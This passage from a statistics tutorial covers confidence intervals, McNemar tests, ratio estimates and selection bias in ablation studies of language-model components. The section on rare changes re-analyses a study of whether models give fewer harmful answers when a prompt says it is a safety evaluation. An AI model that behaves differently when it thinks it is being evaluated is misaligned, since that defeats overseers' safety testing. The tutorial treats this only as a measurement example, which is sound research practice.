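| Bayesian, uniform prior | [0.002, 0.28] | [0.02, 0.41] | 93% |

The last column sums the binomial probabilities of all samples whose interval contains 10%. Samples without flips reduce the coverage of both the bootstrap and the normal formula by 35 percentage points.

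The Clopper-Pearson interval has at least 95% coverage for every true rate, which no useful interval for a mean logit difference can guarantee, but it is usually wider than necessary. The Wilson interval's coverage is close to 95% on average but varies with the true rate θ. For ten facts and a true rate just below 1.8%, its coverage drops to 83%, because even a single flip puts the whole interval above the true rate. Clopper-Pearson is therefore safer when flips are likely to be very rare.

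In SciPy, `binomtest(k, n).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` computes the Wilson interval, and `method="exact"` gives Clopper-Pearson. In the counting study, the Wilson interval is 87% to 100% for 26 out of 26 pairs and 80% to 99% for 23 out of 24. Both intervals may be too narrow, because the pairs came from only five random seeds and pairs from the same seed share their background text.

Showing that flips are rare takes many facts. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit after zero flips is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 17% for 20 facts and 7% for 50. It falls below 5% only with 72 or more facts.

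### How the intervals performed in simulations

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated evaluations of language models. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for 80,000 datasets in total. They then computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, with 10,000 resamples for each bootstrap.

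In small datasets, the bootstrap and normal intervals contained the true accuracy much less often than their confidence levels implied. They were also wider than their coverage required. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the intended coverage at all four dataset sizes, while the Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

Much of the bootstrap's failure comes from datasets in which the answers are all right or all wrong. If true accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dataset of n questions is equally likely to have any number of right answers from 0 to n, so two in every n + 1 datasets are all right or all wrong. That is half of the datasets with three questions and 18% of those with ten. The bootstrap and normal intervals have zero width for these datasets, so their average coverage can't exceed 50% for three questions or 82% for ten.

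The design favours the Bayesian interval because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution as its prior, which guarantees correct coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with accuracies concentrated in narrower ranges, such as around 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small datasets, but improved quickly with more questions. A uniform prior is cautious for an ablation study in which most components flip few answers, because it treats flip rates of 10% and 90% as equally plausible.

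In a second simulation, the questions came in groups of five, with 2, 6, 20 or 60 groups. Each group had its own accuracy, as questions about one passage might. Answers from the same group had an average correlation of about 0.6, the value used earlier for paraphrases of a fact. Wilson intervals failed because they treat every answer as independent. Clustered standard errors and a clustered bootstrap also had the wrong coverage in small datasets.

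Only a Bayesian interval based on a model of the groups had the right coverage at every size. To compute it, Bowyer and colleagues drew 10,000 combinations of an overall accuracy and a degree of similarity within groups. They weighted each combination by how probable it made the observed number of right answers in each group, resampled the accuracies using these weights, and took the middle 95% of the resampled values. The simulation also drew its true values from the same prior that the model used.

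If an ablation study uses several paraphrases per fact, researchers can use a simpler method. They decide in advance to count a fact as flipped if most of its paraphrases flip, then compute a Wilson interval with n equal to the number of facts. This loses some information and slightly changes the quantity being estimated, but it doesn't require modeling the correlation between paraphrases of the same fact.

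### Accuracy before and after ablation

When the model gets some answers wrong before the ablation, ablation can also turn wrong answers into right ones. Two accuracy percentages don't show how often each kind of change happened, so researchers need the paired counts. For the constructed facts they are:

| | Right after ablation | Wrong after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 9 | b = 1 |
| Wrong before | c = 0 | 0 |

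Accuracy falls by (b − c)/n, which is 10 percentage points here. Facts whose answers stay right or stay wrong don't affect the numerator.

The exact McNemar test checks whether the changes go in one direction more often than chance would explain. Under the null hypothesis, each of the b + c changes is a fair coin toss between a loss and a gain. The two-sided p-value is twice the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one in the same direction, up to a maximum of 1. If all the changes go in one direction, this is 2 × (1/2)^(b + c), so five changes give p = 0.0625 and six give 0.031. With one gain, seven losses give 0.07 and eight give 0.04.

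These minimum p-values match those of the sign-flip test because McNemar's test is the sign-flip test applied to effects of −1, 0 and 1. Unchanged answers don't affect the p-value, so five losses give p = 0.0625 whether the study has ten prompts or a thousand. The single flip in the constructed data gives p = 1.

Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, used this test in a study of attention heads that copy information from earlier in a text. In each prompt, Bayram hid a random five-character passphrase in a long passage and asked the model to repeat it. The models encode word positions by rotating parts of each head's internal vectors at different speeds. In 30 of these heads in OLMo-2-7B, an open model, Bayram set the 16 slowest-rotating of the 128 dimensions to zero. Bayram then repeated this on the same 200 prompts with the 16 fastest-rotating dimensions instead.

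Accuracy was 88.5% without the slow dimensions and 100% without the fast ones. The two ablations gave different results on 23 of the 200 prompts, and each time removing the slow dimensions led to the wrong answer. McNemar's test gives p = 2 × (1/2)²³ = 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, and the bootstrap interval for the difference in accuracy is [−0.16, −0.08]. Since all the changes went one way, the size of the difference equals the share of prompts that changed, which has a Wilson interval of [0.08, 0.17]. With 23 changes among 200 prompts, the bootstrap and Wilson intervals nearly agree in magnitude.

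The bootstrap and Wilson intervals differ for the study's most dramatic result. Bayram also disabled all 87 of the model's retrieval heads completely, and accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.00. Disabling 87 random heads instead had no effect. Because the effect is 1 for every prompt with the retrieval heads disabled, every bootstrap resample gives the same result and the interval is [1, 1]. For the random heads it is [0, 0]. The study used 50 prompts at each of three text lengths. For the 50 prompts of one length, the Wilson interval for the share of answers lost is 0.93 to 1 with the retrieval heads disabled and 0 to 0.07 with the random heads disabled. The Wilson intervals support the conclusion just as clearly, while allowing for exceptions among untested prompts.

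Comparing two ablations, as Bayram did, also avoids a problem in the many studies that keep only the prompts the model answers correctly before the ablation. On those prompts, every change must be a loss, so c is always zero. McNemar's test requires that changes could go either way, so six losses are "significant" here even if any random disturbance would have caused them. In such studies, researchers should compare the component with a control ablation, such as the same number of random heads, on the same prompts, because either ablation can then be the one that causes an error.

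Bowyer and colleagues also tested intervals for the size of an accuracy difference by simulating two models answering the same questions, which corresponds to one model with and without an ablation. The bootstrap and normal intervals again had coverage far below the intended level in small datasets, even with correct pairing. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a paired Bayesian interval, which estimates both accuracies and the correlation between the two models' answers.

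### Floors and ceilings

Ablation can't lower accuracy by more than the model's original accuracy. In the counting study, when models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, median accuracy on 1,000-token texts was 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. If a model gets three of ten prompts right, ablation can make at most three correct answers wrong, and McNemar's test can't give a p-value below 0.25 for that drop.

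Shan and colleagues ran into this floor with much longer texts. Neither of their two main models correctly answered any of the ten test prompts with ten records, so they switched to prompts with three records that the models answered correctly. This made the experiment possible, but its result applies to easier prompts.

Their ablation of retrieval heads shows another way to avoid the floor. Of 100 prompts with one to five records, Qwen initially answered 87 correctly and Gemma 63. Ablating the selected heads made 67.5% of Qwen's correct answers and 33.3% of Gemma's wrong, compared with 8.8% and 12.5% for random heads. Across all 100 prompts, ablating the selected heads moved Qwen's count by 54.5% of the true count and Gemma's by 24.7%, compared with 4.0% and 6.0% for random heads. This graded measure can capture a change from one wrong count to another, so it also uses the 37 prompts that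 Gemma initially got wrong. But it ignores the direction of the change and so can't be negative, which means it also needs the random control.

A model may also answer so confidently that a real effect changes none of its answers. When Bayram removed 16 dimensions from one head at a time, accuracy stayed at 1.00 for all 30 heads, which Bayram attributes to "insufficient leverage at ceiling" rather than to the absence of an effect. Removing dimensions from all 30 heads at once had a larger effect as more were removed. Accuracy was 98.5% after removing the 8 slowest dimensions, or three correct answers lost out of 200, which would give p = 0.25. After removing 32, it was 17.5%.

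### When changes are rare

A few changed answers keep the bootstrap from collapsing completely, but it can still be unstable. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* tested whether models behave differently when a prompt describes itself as part of a safety evaluation. One model, OLMo-3-Instruct, gave only 48 harmful answers out of 840, and 29 of them came from one of the 20 test items. That item is missing from 36% of resamples.

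The study used a regression to test whether the training that turned the base model into OLMo-3-Instruct changed the effect of the evaluation wording on harmful answers. The standard formula gave p = 0.025, while a bootstrap of the 20 items gave p = 0.18. The study left out 26 of the 1,000 resamples because harmful answers varied too little in them to fit the regression. It kept 0.025 as its main result because the estimated effect had the same sign in 99.5% of resamples and only its standard error was unstable.

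That is a reasonable argument about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't make 0.025 reliable. The formula is a large-sample approximation applied here to 20 items, and the resamples all draw on the same few items with harmful answers. The counts per item are easier to interpret. On six items, harmful answers were less frequent with the evaluation wording than with wording that described a live user, and on the other 14 they were equally frequent. For this comparison, the study reports p = 0.024 from a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size. But six non-zero differences can't give an exact p-value below 0.031, so the reported figure must come from an approximation.

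Ablation studies have the same problem if they express rare flips as odds ratios or fit a logistic regression. In the 35% of resamples of the constructed data that omit fact 6, the odds of a flip are zero and their logarithm is minus infinity. Bowyer and colleagues found that some bootstrap intervals for odds ratios were about 10¹⁴ wide. A difference in flip rates stays finite, so it is a better choice for small samples.

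Researchers can estimate beforehand how many prompts they need. The evaluation-context study's forecasts for McNemar's test match the approximation

n ≈ 7.85 × (share of answers that change) / (net change)²

for an 80% chance of a significant result. When 18.2% of answers changed and the net change was 11.8 percentage points, the forecast was 103 pairs. When 20.7% changed but the changes mostly cancelled out, leaving a net change of 4.3 points, it was 884. If an ablation flips 10% of answers and its control flips none, the formula gives about 79 facts.

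### Flips or logit differences

Counting only changed answers loses much of the information in the ten constructed facts. All ten logit differences fall, so the sign-flip test gives p = 0.002, but only one answer changes, which gives p = 1. If effects of this size are normally distributed, measuring logit differences on about ten facts gives an 80% chance of a significant result. Counting changed answers requires about 79 facts for the same chance if 10% of answers change.

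An answer flips when the effect d is larger than the clean logit difference, so the flip rate depends on both how much the component contributes and how confident the model was before ablation. This is why ablation flips fact 6 but not fact 10, where its effect is more than four times as large. A study of facts the model answers confidently will find fewer flips for the same component than a study of borderline facts, so very different flip rates don't necessarily mean that the component's contribution differs.

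But flips are closer to what a user would notice. A fall in the logit difference from 3.0 to 2.1 has no visible effect if the model always gives its most likely answer. The logit difference can also stay positive while the model switches to a third answer. For longer outputs, such as a five-character passphrase or a refusal, there may be no single pair of tokens to compare.

The choice of measure should therefore depend on the claim. If the claim is that a component contributes to the right answer, the logit difference is the better main measure for 5 to 50 prompts, and the number of flipped answers is a useful addition. If the claim is that the model fails without the component, flipped answers are the direct evidence, and the study needs enough prompts to measure how often they occur.

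## Effects reported as percentages or in standard deviations

Papers often express an ablation effect as a share of the original logit difference, as in "the head accounts for 40% of the logit difference". An effect of 1 logit is hard to judge without knowing whether the original difference was 2 or 20, and percentages make it easier to compare models whose logits have different scales. But the original logit difference is also an average over a few prompts, so dividing by it adds uncertainty.

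The shares of all components need not add up to 100%, though the phrase "accounts for" also suggests that they do. When a behaviour needs two components, ablating either one removes it entirely, so each "accounts for" 100%.

The percentage also depends on the choice of zero point. Dividing by the clean logit difference sets zero at no preference between the two answers. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead set zero at the model's score on a counterpart prompt that calls for the other answer. If that score averaged −2.5 in the constructed example, the denominator would be 5.0 and the same component would account for 20% instead of 40%.

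### The ratio of means and the mean of ratios

The ten constructed facts have a mean effect of 1.00 and a mean clean logit difference of 2.50, so the ratio of means is 0.40. Alternatively, researchers can calculate the share for each fact and then average the shares:

| Fact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share removed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 8.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

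The mean of these ratios is 1.10, which would mean that ablation removes 110% of the logit difference, although nine of the ten facts keep part of theirs. Fact 6 causes the discrepancy because its clean logit difference is only 0.1. Without fact 6, the mean of ratios is 0.34 and the ratio of means is 0.37.

The ratio of means is itself a weighted average of the per-fact shares, with each fact weighted by its clean logit difference:

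Σdᵢ / Σxᵢ = Σxᵢ(dᵢ/xᵢ) / Σxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the clean value for fact i. Fact 6 has 0.4% of the weight in this average, compared with 10% in the mean of ratios.

Published work uses both the ratio of means and the mean of ratios. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examines the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The test ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the logit difference remains. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% is a ratio of means. Averaging the per-prompt percentages gave substantially higher figures, and several prompts had values in the tens of thousands of percent. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic in language models, uses the mean of ratios and enlarges its circuit until that mean is between 99% and 101%. With this rule, one prompt with a weak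 baseline could determine when the search stops.

Researchers disagree about what the extreme percentages mean. Miller and colleagues find them concerning, because a circuit may match the model on average only because very high and very low scores cancel out. Wu and colleagues consider the variation largely harmless. They selected a separate circuit for each prompt and still found one prompt on which the error was about 20 times the behaviour. Such large relative errors occurred mostly where the full model's behaviour was close to zero, but the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be larger where the behaviour was stronger.

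This convincingly explains the extreme values, but probably not all the variation. Miller and colleagues also found that the middle half of prompts could span up to 50 percentage points, and a few near-zero baselines would hardly affect the middle half. Wu and colleagues themselves found that weak behaviour depends on a larger number of minor connections, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of it.

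The mean of ratios may also have no population value to estimate. This happens when clean logit differences in the pool vary continuously across zero, because a few ratios are then extremely large. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007), a guide to confidence limits, describes the case where the numerator and denominator are independent and normally distributed around zero. The average of many such ratios is exactly as variable as a single ratio, so adding prompts doesn't make the estimate more precise.

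### Bootstrapping a ratio

To bootstrap the ratio of means, the program recomputes both the numerator and the denominator in each resample. Only one line of the earlier code for the mean effect changes:

```
est[b] = sum(d[rows]) / sum(clean[rows])
```

The percentile interval for the ten facts is about [0.22, 0.62]. Like the interval for the mean effect, it is somewhat too narrow at this sample size.

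A common shortcut is to calculate an interval for the effect in logits and divide both ends by the baseline, 2.50, as if the baseline were known exactly. Franz calls this the zero-variance method and advises against it because it often makes intervals too narrow. Here it makes the t interval slightly too wide, at [0.12, 0.68], because facts with larger clean values tend to have larger effects, so the variation in the two partly cancels in the ratio.

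Bootstrapping the mean of ratios gives a distribution with separate groups, depending on how often a resample includes fact 6:

| Copies of fact 6 | Share of resamples | Typical mean of ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.34 |
| 1 | 39% | 1.10 |
| 2 | 19% | 1.87 |
| 3 or more | 7% | 2.6 or higher |

Almost no resamples fall between the first two groups. The percentile interval is about [0.23, 2.7], and its width depends almost entirely on one prompt that the model barely answered correctly. A histogram of the resampled values shows this problem clearly.

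For the ratio of means, a formula gives a standard error without resampling. Let R be the estimated ratio, and calculate eᵢ = dᵢ − Rxᵢ for each fact. These residuals show how far each effect is from the overall share of its own baseline. The linearised standard error, which approximates the ratio by a straight line near the estimate, is

SE(R) = s(e) / (√n × x̄),

where s(e) is the standard deviation of the residuals and x̄ is the mean clean value. For the ten facts it is 0.862/(3.162 × 2.50) = 0.109. With the t multiplier of 2.262, the interval is 0.40 ± 0.25, or about [0.15, 0.65].

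### Fieller's method

The linearised interval becomes unreliable when the baseline is close to zero. Fieller's method, from 1940, avoids the approximation by testing each possible share. If the true share is ρ, the quantity dᵢ − ρxᵢ has a mean of zero in the pool. For each candidate ρ, researchers can compute this quantity for every fact, run an ordinary t test, and keep ρ if the test doesn't reject it.

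The values they keep satisfy a quadratic inequality, so no search is necessary:

(x̄² − t²vₓ)ρ² − 2(x̄d̄ − t²c)ρ + (d̄² − t²v_d) ≤ 0.

Here d̄ is the mean effect, vₓ and v_d are the squared standard errors of the two means, and c is the covariance of the means. For the ten facts, the inequality is 5.70ρ² − 4.50ρ + 0.51 ≤ 0, which gives the interval [0.14, 0.65]. This interval is almost the same as the linearised one because the mean baseline is 7.7 standard errors from zero.

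The result is a bounded interval only if the first coefficient is positive, which requires the mean baseline to be more than t standard errors from zero. If the ten facts were harder, so that every clean and ablated logit difference was 2.0 lower, the effects would stay the same, but the mean baseline would be 0.50, only 1.5 standard errors from zero. The estimated share would be 200%, and Fieller's confidence set would include every value except those between −239% and 71%.

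This unbounded set excludes shares near zero because the mean effect is clearly positive, with a t interval from 0.30 to 1.70. It includes very large positive and negative shares because the true baseline could be slightly above or below zero. The linearised interval for the same data is [−0.6, 4.6], which wrongly includes zero and leaves out the very large shares. If the mean effect were also not clearly different from zero, Fieller's set could be the whole number line, and the data would not rule out any share at this confidence level.

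The three cases can be shown on a plot with the mean baseline on the horizontal axis and the mean effect on the vertical axis. The ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the observed point. An ellipse around the point represents the uncertainty, and the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse have the limiting slopes. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, where the baseline is zero, the possible slopes include arbitrarily steep ones. If it surrounds the origin, they include every slope.

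*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) cites several proofs that any method which always gives finite intervals for a ratio can fall short of its intended confidence level by any amount. Percentile and BCa intervals are always finite, so they have this problem. Franz gives an example from published data in which the denominator was only just significantly different from zero. Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while all the other methods he applied gave upper limits below 10.

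Franz considers the linearised and ordinary bootstrap intervals acceptable too if the mean baseline is at least three standard errors from zero. For skewed data he recommends Hwang's method, which works like the bootstrap-t. It replaces Student's t value in Fieller's method with values from the resamples, so it can also produce unbounded sets. All the bootstrap methods had slightly low coverage in his simulations with fewer than 15 pairs. Zrimšek and Štrumbelj reviewed a simulation study with 13 and 15 observations, in which Fieller and linearised intervals were marginally better than bootstrap ones. Fieller's method is therefore a sensible default for most small ablation studies.

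### Remedies for weak baselines

Researchers have several ways to keep weak baselines from dominating a percentage, but most of them also change what the study estimates.

| Summary | Ten facts | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ratios | 1.10 | The average share, with every fact counting equally |
| Ratio of means | 0.40 | The share of the pool's total logit difference |
| Mean of ratios, clean value at least 1.0 | 0.34 | The average share among facts with a clear lead |
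| Mean of ratios, capped at 1 | 0.40 | The average share, with a reversed answer counted as a complete loss |
| Median of ratios | 0.25 | The share for a typical fact |
| Mean effect | 1.00 logits | The average fall in the logit difference |

Dropping prompts with weak baselines restricts the claim to facts that the model answers confidently. In this example, it also excludes the only fact whose answer changes under ablation. The result also depends on the threshold. Requiring a clean value of at least 2.1 would exclude facts 1, 3 and 6 and raise the mean of ratios from 0.34 to 0.39. Researchers should fix the threshold before they see the effects and report how many prompts it excludes.

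Capping keeps all the prompts but limits the influence of each one. *Query Circuits* (2025) uses a capped score. It divides the deviation of a circuit's output from the full model's by the baseline, and treats any deviation larger than the baseline as equal to it, so the score stays between 0 and 1. A cap gives 0.40 for the constructed facts, which matches the ratio of means only by coincidence. Capping also gives the same value to an answer that ablation barely reverses and one that it reverses strongly.

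The median of ratios usually exists even when the mean doesn't, and fact 6 has little influence on it. Its exact interval, from the third smallest to the third largest ratio, is [0.2, 0.5] and has 89% coverage. However, the median gives facts with large baselines no extra weight, so it doesn't describe the share of the total. It also doesn't correct for negative baselines. If the wrong answer initially scores 0.1 higher than the right one and ablation widens that gap by 0.8, the ratio is −8, which wrongly suggests that ablation helped. In Franz's simulations, trimming the extreme ratios made the estimate less variable, but it was still a biased estimate of the ratio of means.

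One 2026 study of attention heads discarded resamples with a small denominator, which leaves the estimate unchanged but distorts the interval. In the harder version of the ten facts, about 6% of resamples have a negative mean baseline, and others have one barely above zero. These resamples reflect uncertainty about the baseline, so discarding them makes the share look better known than it is. Reporting a percentage only when Fieller's interval is finite causes a similar problem. Franz notes that the reported intervals can then have arbitrarily low coverage.

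Reporting the effect in logits avoids the denominator. It makes comparisons between models harder, but readers can calculate the ratio of means if the study also gives the mean clean logit difference. When the baseline is weak, the two means and their intervals are more useful than any percentage.

### A 43.8% reduction with an interval up to 180%

*Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* reports a percentage with an unusually wide interval. Each of its 35 images contains two regions of the same colour that look different because of their surroundings. The study defines the illusion signal as the difference between the model's average activations in the two regions. Setting 140 channels in one layer to zero reduced this signal in a later layer by 43.8%, with a bootstrap interval from 23.4% to 180.2%.

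The study doesn't give a formula for the percentage, so it could be a ratio of means or a mean of ratios. According to the study, ablation reverses the signal in some resamples, which fits the inhibitory role of many of the ablated channels. A reduction of more than 100% means that the signal has changed sign, but this can happen either because the reduction is unusually large or because the original signal was small.

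The study's other results point to a small baseline. It repeated the ablation with different thresholds for selecting channels:

| Channels ablated | Reduction | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 341 | 59.5% | 43.0% to 154.0% | 2.6 |
| 268 | 49.4% | 31.0% to 155.9% | 3.2 |
| 140 | 43.8% | 23.4% to 180.2% | 4.1 |
| 44 | 9.1% | 2.7% to 38.2% | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5.4% | 1.6% to 29.6% | 5.5 |

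The upper end of the interval is several times the estimate in every row. This includes the last two rows, where the upper end is far below 100% and no reversal is involved. The effects in all the rows are divided by the same baseline, so uncertainty in that baseline would stretch every interval upwards.

The standardised effects also support this explanation. The average reduction is about 5 standard errors from zero, but the original signal is only 2.3 or 3.9, depending on how the study combined the channels into one number. The study doesn't report which version it used for the ablation. By Franz's rule of three standard errors, the 2.3 version would be too weak for an ordinary bootstrap interval.

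The study also tested the ablation on held-out images, leaving out one image at a time when selecting the channels. The median reduction was 21.8%, and the reduction was positive on 32 of the 35 images. The study gives selection bias as the reason for the drop from 43.8%, but all 140 channels passed the threshold in every split, so the ablated channels can't have changed much. Part of the drop may instead come from switching to a median of single-image percentages. In the constructed data, the same switch lowers the share from 0.40 to 0.25 without any selection. The study also notes that near-zero baselines caused extreme outliers in this test and made the percentages unstable.

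The evidence that ablation weakens the signal is therefore much better than the evidence that it removes 43.8% of it.

### Effects in standard deviations

Some papers divide the mean effect by a standard deviation instead of a baseline. For paired data, Cohen's d is

Cohen's d = mean effect / standard deviation of the effects.

For the ten facts, Cohen's d is 1.00/0.983 = 1.02. Multiplying d by √n gives the usual t statistic, 3.2 here, so d is the t statistic without the factor of √n.

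In small samples Cohen's d is too large on average, because dividing by an estimated standard deviation inflates the result more when the estimate is too low than it shrinks it when the estimate is too high. Hedges' correction, which assumes normally distributed effects, multiplies it by approximately

1 − 3/(4(n − 1) − 1).

The corrected value is called Hedges' g. The factor is 0.80 for five facts and 0.914 for ten, where it reduces 1.02 to 0.93. For the 35 images in the illusion study it is 0.978, which reduces the ablation's Cohen's d from 0.849 to the reported Hedges' g of 0.830. The correction removes the average bias but doesn't make the estimate more precise. The bootstrap interval for the uncorrected value of 0.849 runs from 0.553 to 1.239.

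Cohen's d measures how consistent an effect is across prompts, not how large it is. A component that lowers the logit difference by 0.010 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.001, has a Cohen's d of 10 but hardly affects the model. In the constructed data, removing fact 10 lowers the mean effect but raises Cohen's d from 1.02 to 1.54, because the remaining effects are more alike. A component that is crucial for a few facts can therefore score lower than one that matters slightly for all of them.

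Cohen's d also depends on the study design. Averaging over several paraphrases of each fact reduces the variation between effects, which raises d even though the component is the same. With five paraphrases per fact and the earlier correlation of 0.6, d increases by about 21%.

Researchers can also choose a different standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation of the clean scores gives 0.97 for the ten facts, close to the paired value, but the two can differ several-fold when clean and ablated scores are strongly correlated. The illusion study reports its original signal as 0.663 using Cohen's d and 1.392 using Glass's Δ, which divides by the standard deviation of only one condition. The usual labels, such as "large" for values above 0.8, are therefore a poor guide to how important a component is. A standardised effect is most useful for working out how many prompts a t test needs.

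## When components, prompts or ablation methods were chosen from the same data

An ordinary bootstrap resamples the prompts but leaves the researchers' earlier choices fixed, including which component they ablated, which prompts they kept and what they put in place of the component's output. This is correct if they made those choices before seeing the data. But researchers often ablate every attention head in a model, pick the one with the largest effect and compute its interval from the same prompts. The estimated effect is then too large on average, and the interval doesn't correct for this.

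### The best of 144 heads

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Suppose that none of them has any average effect on a task, that effects are normally distributed across prompts, and that researchers ablate every head on the same ten prompts. At this sample size, 95% percentile bootstrap intervals miss the true mean about 9.6% of the time, so about 14 heads would have intervals that exclude zero, compared with about seven using Student's t intervals.

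Picking the largest effect makes the problem worse. If all 144 heads have a true mean effect of zero and their estimates are independent, the largest estimate lies about 2.6 standard errors above zero on average. The standard error in the constructed data is 0.31, so that head would appear to have an effect of about 0.8 logits. Bootstrapping it on the same prompts keeps the whole exaggeration, because the resampled means centre on the observed mean. A typical interval would run from about 0.2 to 1.4.

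The component in the constructed table could be a winner of this kind. Its mean effect is 3.2 times its estimated standard error, which is good evidence if the researchers named the component in advance (p = 0.01). If they picked it as the best of 144 heads, that ratio is unremarkable, because with independent estimates at least one of 144 ineffective heads would reach it in about half of such studies.

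Selection exaggerates real effects too. When several heads have similar true effects, the one ranked first is usually one whose effect happened to be larger on the chosen prompts than it is on average. The exaggeration is small only if one head's effect is so much larger than the others' that it would rank first on almost any set of prompts.

### Separate prompts for selection and testing

The most direct remedy is to measure the chosen component on prompts that played no part in choosing it:

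1. Divide the facts at random into a selection set and a test set.
2. Ablate all the candidates on the selection set and choose a component.
3. Fix the component, the ablation method and the measure.
4. Compute the effect and its interval from the test set alone.

Luck in the selection set does not carry over to the test set, so selection doesn't bias the new estimate. This holds only if each resampling unit is entirely in one set. If paraphrases of one fact are in both, a fact that made the component's effect look large during selection will also make it look large in the test.

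Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used this design to test GPT-2 small on prompts that list four words and then repeat the first three, so that the fourth is the right answer. Huang ablated all 144 heads on 100 prompts, chose the five with the largest effects and measured them on another 100. Ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, with a bootstrap interval from 0.353 to 0.474. The effect is therefore not a product of selection, though Huang notes that the study did not test whether a different split would have led to the same heads.

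Giving up half the data does little harm with 200 prompts but a lot with ten. Testing on five facts instead of ten widens the t interval for effects like the constructed ones from ±0.70 to ±1.22, and no result on five facts can reach the 5% level in a sign-flip test. Five facts are also a poor basis for choosing the right head. If researchers can find more facts, it is better to use all ten for selection and test on the new ones. Testing the chosen head takes two runs of the model per prompt, whereas ablating every head in GPT-2 small takes 145.

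Researchers can also shorten the list of candidates before they look at any ablation effects. *ObserverBench* (2026) ranked 784 heads by how strongly they attended to the relevant value in the prompt, then ablated only the top 32 on a separate set of prompts. It chose eight of these by the lower bounds of their bootstrap intervals, which favours heads with consistent effects over heads with large effects on only a few prompts. These bounds can't serve as evidence of the effect's size because they come from the prompts used for selection. The study therefore measured the effect on another 256 prompts, where the chosen heads had a much larger effect than matched control heads.

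### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting uses every fact for both selection and testing. With ten facts, researchers can form five folds of two facts each. For each fold, they choose a component using the other eight facts, then measure its effect on the two facts in the fold. This gives each fact one effect, measured for a component chosen without that fact, and the bootstrap resamples these ten effects.

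This keeps the sample size at ten, but the selected head may differ between folds. The average then describes how well the selection rule works rather than what one particular head does, so researchers should check which heads were selected in each fold. Any two selections also share six of their eight facts, and an ordinary bootstrap of the ten effects ignores the resulting dependence.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) is a good template for such a study. It examines how four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recall facts that change over time, such as which team Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2010 and in 2020. One of its questions is whether the right answer depends on attention heads that read information about the subject differently for different relations.

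They divided the facts into five folds by subject and relation, so that all the prompts for "Cristiano Ronaldo played for", whatever the year, were in the same fold. On four folds, they scored each head by how much its attention to the subject changed when they swapped the relation, minus how much it changed when they swapped the year. They selected the top 10% of heads and ablated them together on the fifth fold, removing only what each head carried from the subject's last token to the end of the prompt. Because the score doesn't use the model's answers, it is less likely to favor heads whose measured effects are large by chance, even without the held-out fold.

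For each fold, Niwa and colleagues also drew 20 random sets of heads as controls, with the same number of heads per layer as the selected set and contributions of similar size. Ablating the selected heads flipped 52% to 67% of correct answers, depending on the model, compared with 8% to 12% for the random sets. To get intervals for each flip rate and for the paired difference between selected and random heads, they resampled whole subject-relation groups 2,000 times. The difference was positive in all four models.

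As described, this bootstrap treats the selected heads and the random sets as fixed, so its intervals leave out the uncertainty from choosing them. That probably doesn't matter here, because the gap is at least 40 percentage points in every model.

### Repeating the selection in every resample

Researchers can also make selection part of the bootstrap. The program draws ten facts, ranks all 144 heads on them, records the top-ranked head and its effect, and repeats this thousands of times. This needs no further model runs if the researchers saved the effect of every head on every fact.

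Repeating the selection in each resample shows how much the choice of head depends on the prompts. A head that is selected in 95% of resamples is a much safer choice than one selected in 20%. But the effects of the heads selected this way are even more exaggerated than the original estimate. In the example with 144 ineffective heads, the observed means already vary by chance, and resampling raises their variance to about 1.9 times the original. The largest mean in a resample is therefore about 2.6 × √1.9 = 3.6 standard errors above zero. A percentile interval computed from these largest means is further from the true effect than one that keeps the originally selected head in every resample.

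Researchers could treat the increase from 2.6 to 3.6 as an estimate of the bias and subtract it from the original result. That would leave 1.6 standard errors. The true effect is zero, so the correction removes little more than a third of the exaggeration.

Researchers can make better use of the resamples by testing each winner on the facts its resample left out, about 3.5 of the ten on average. The average of these held-out effects is free of the exaggeration, but their spread is not a confidence interval because the resamples share most of their facts. Researchers who combine the bootstrap with cross-fitting also have to assign facts to folds before resampling. Otherwise, copies of the same fact can end up on both sides of a split.

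### Correcting for many comparisons

Researchers who test all 144 heads on the same ten prompts can widen each interval with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. If each interval has its nominal coverage, all 144 will contain their true values in at least 95% of studies. The interval for the head with the largest estimated effect will therefore contain its true value at least that often.

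This protection makes intervals much wider in small samples. Each interval needs 99.965% coverage, which raises the t multiplier for ten facts from 2.26 to 5.57. The interval for the constructed data grows from [0.30, 1.70] to [−0.73, 2.73]. With 50 facts, the multiplier rises only from 2.01 to 3.85. A percentile interval is unusable at this level, because fewer than two of 10,000 resampled means lie beyond each end. The sign-flip test also cannot reach significance with ten facts, because its smallest possible p-value, 0.002, becomes 0.28 when multiplied by 144. It needs at least 13 facts to get below 0.05.

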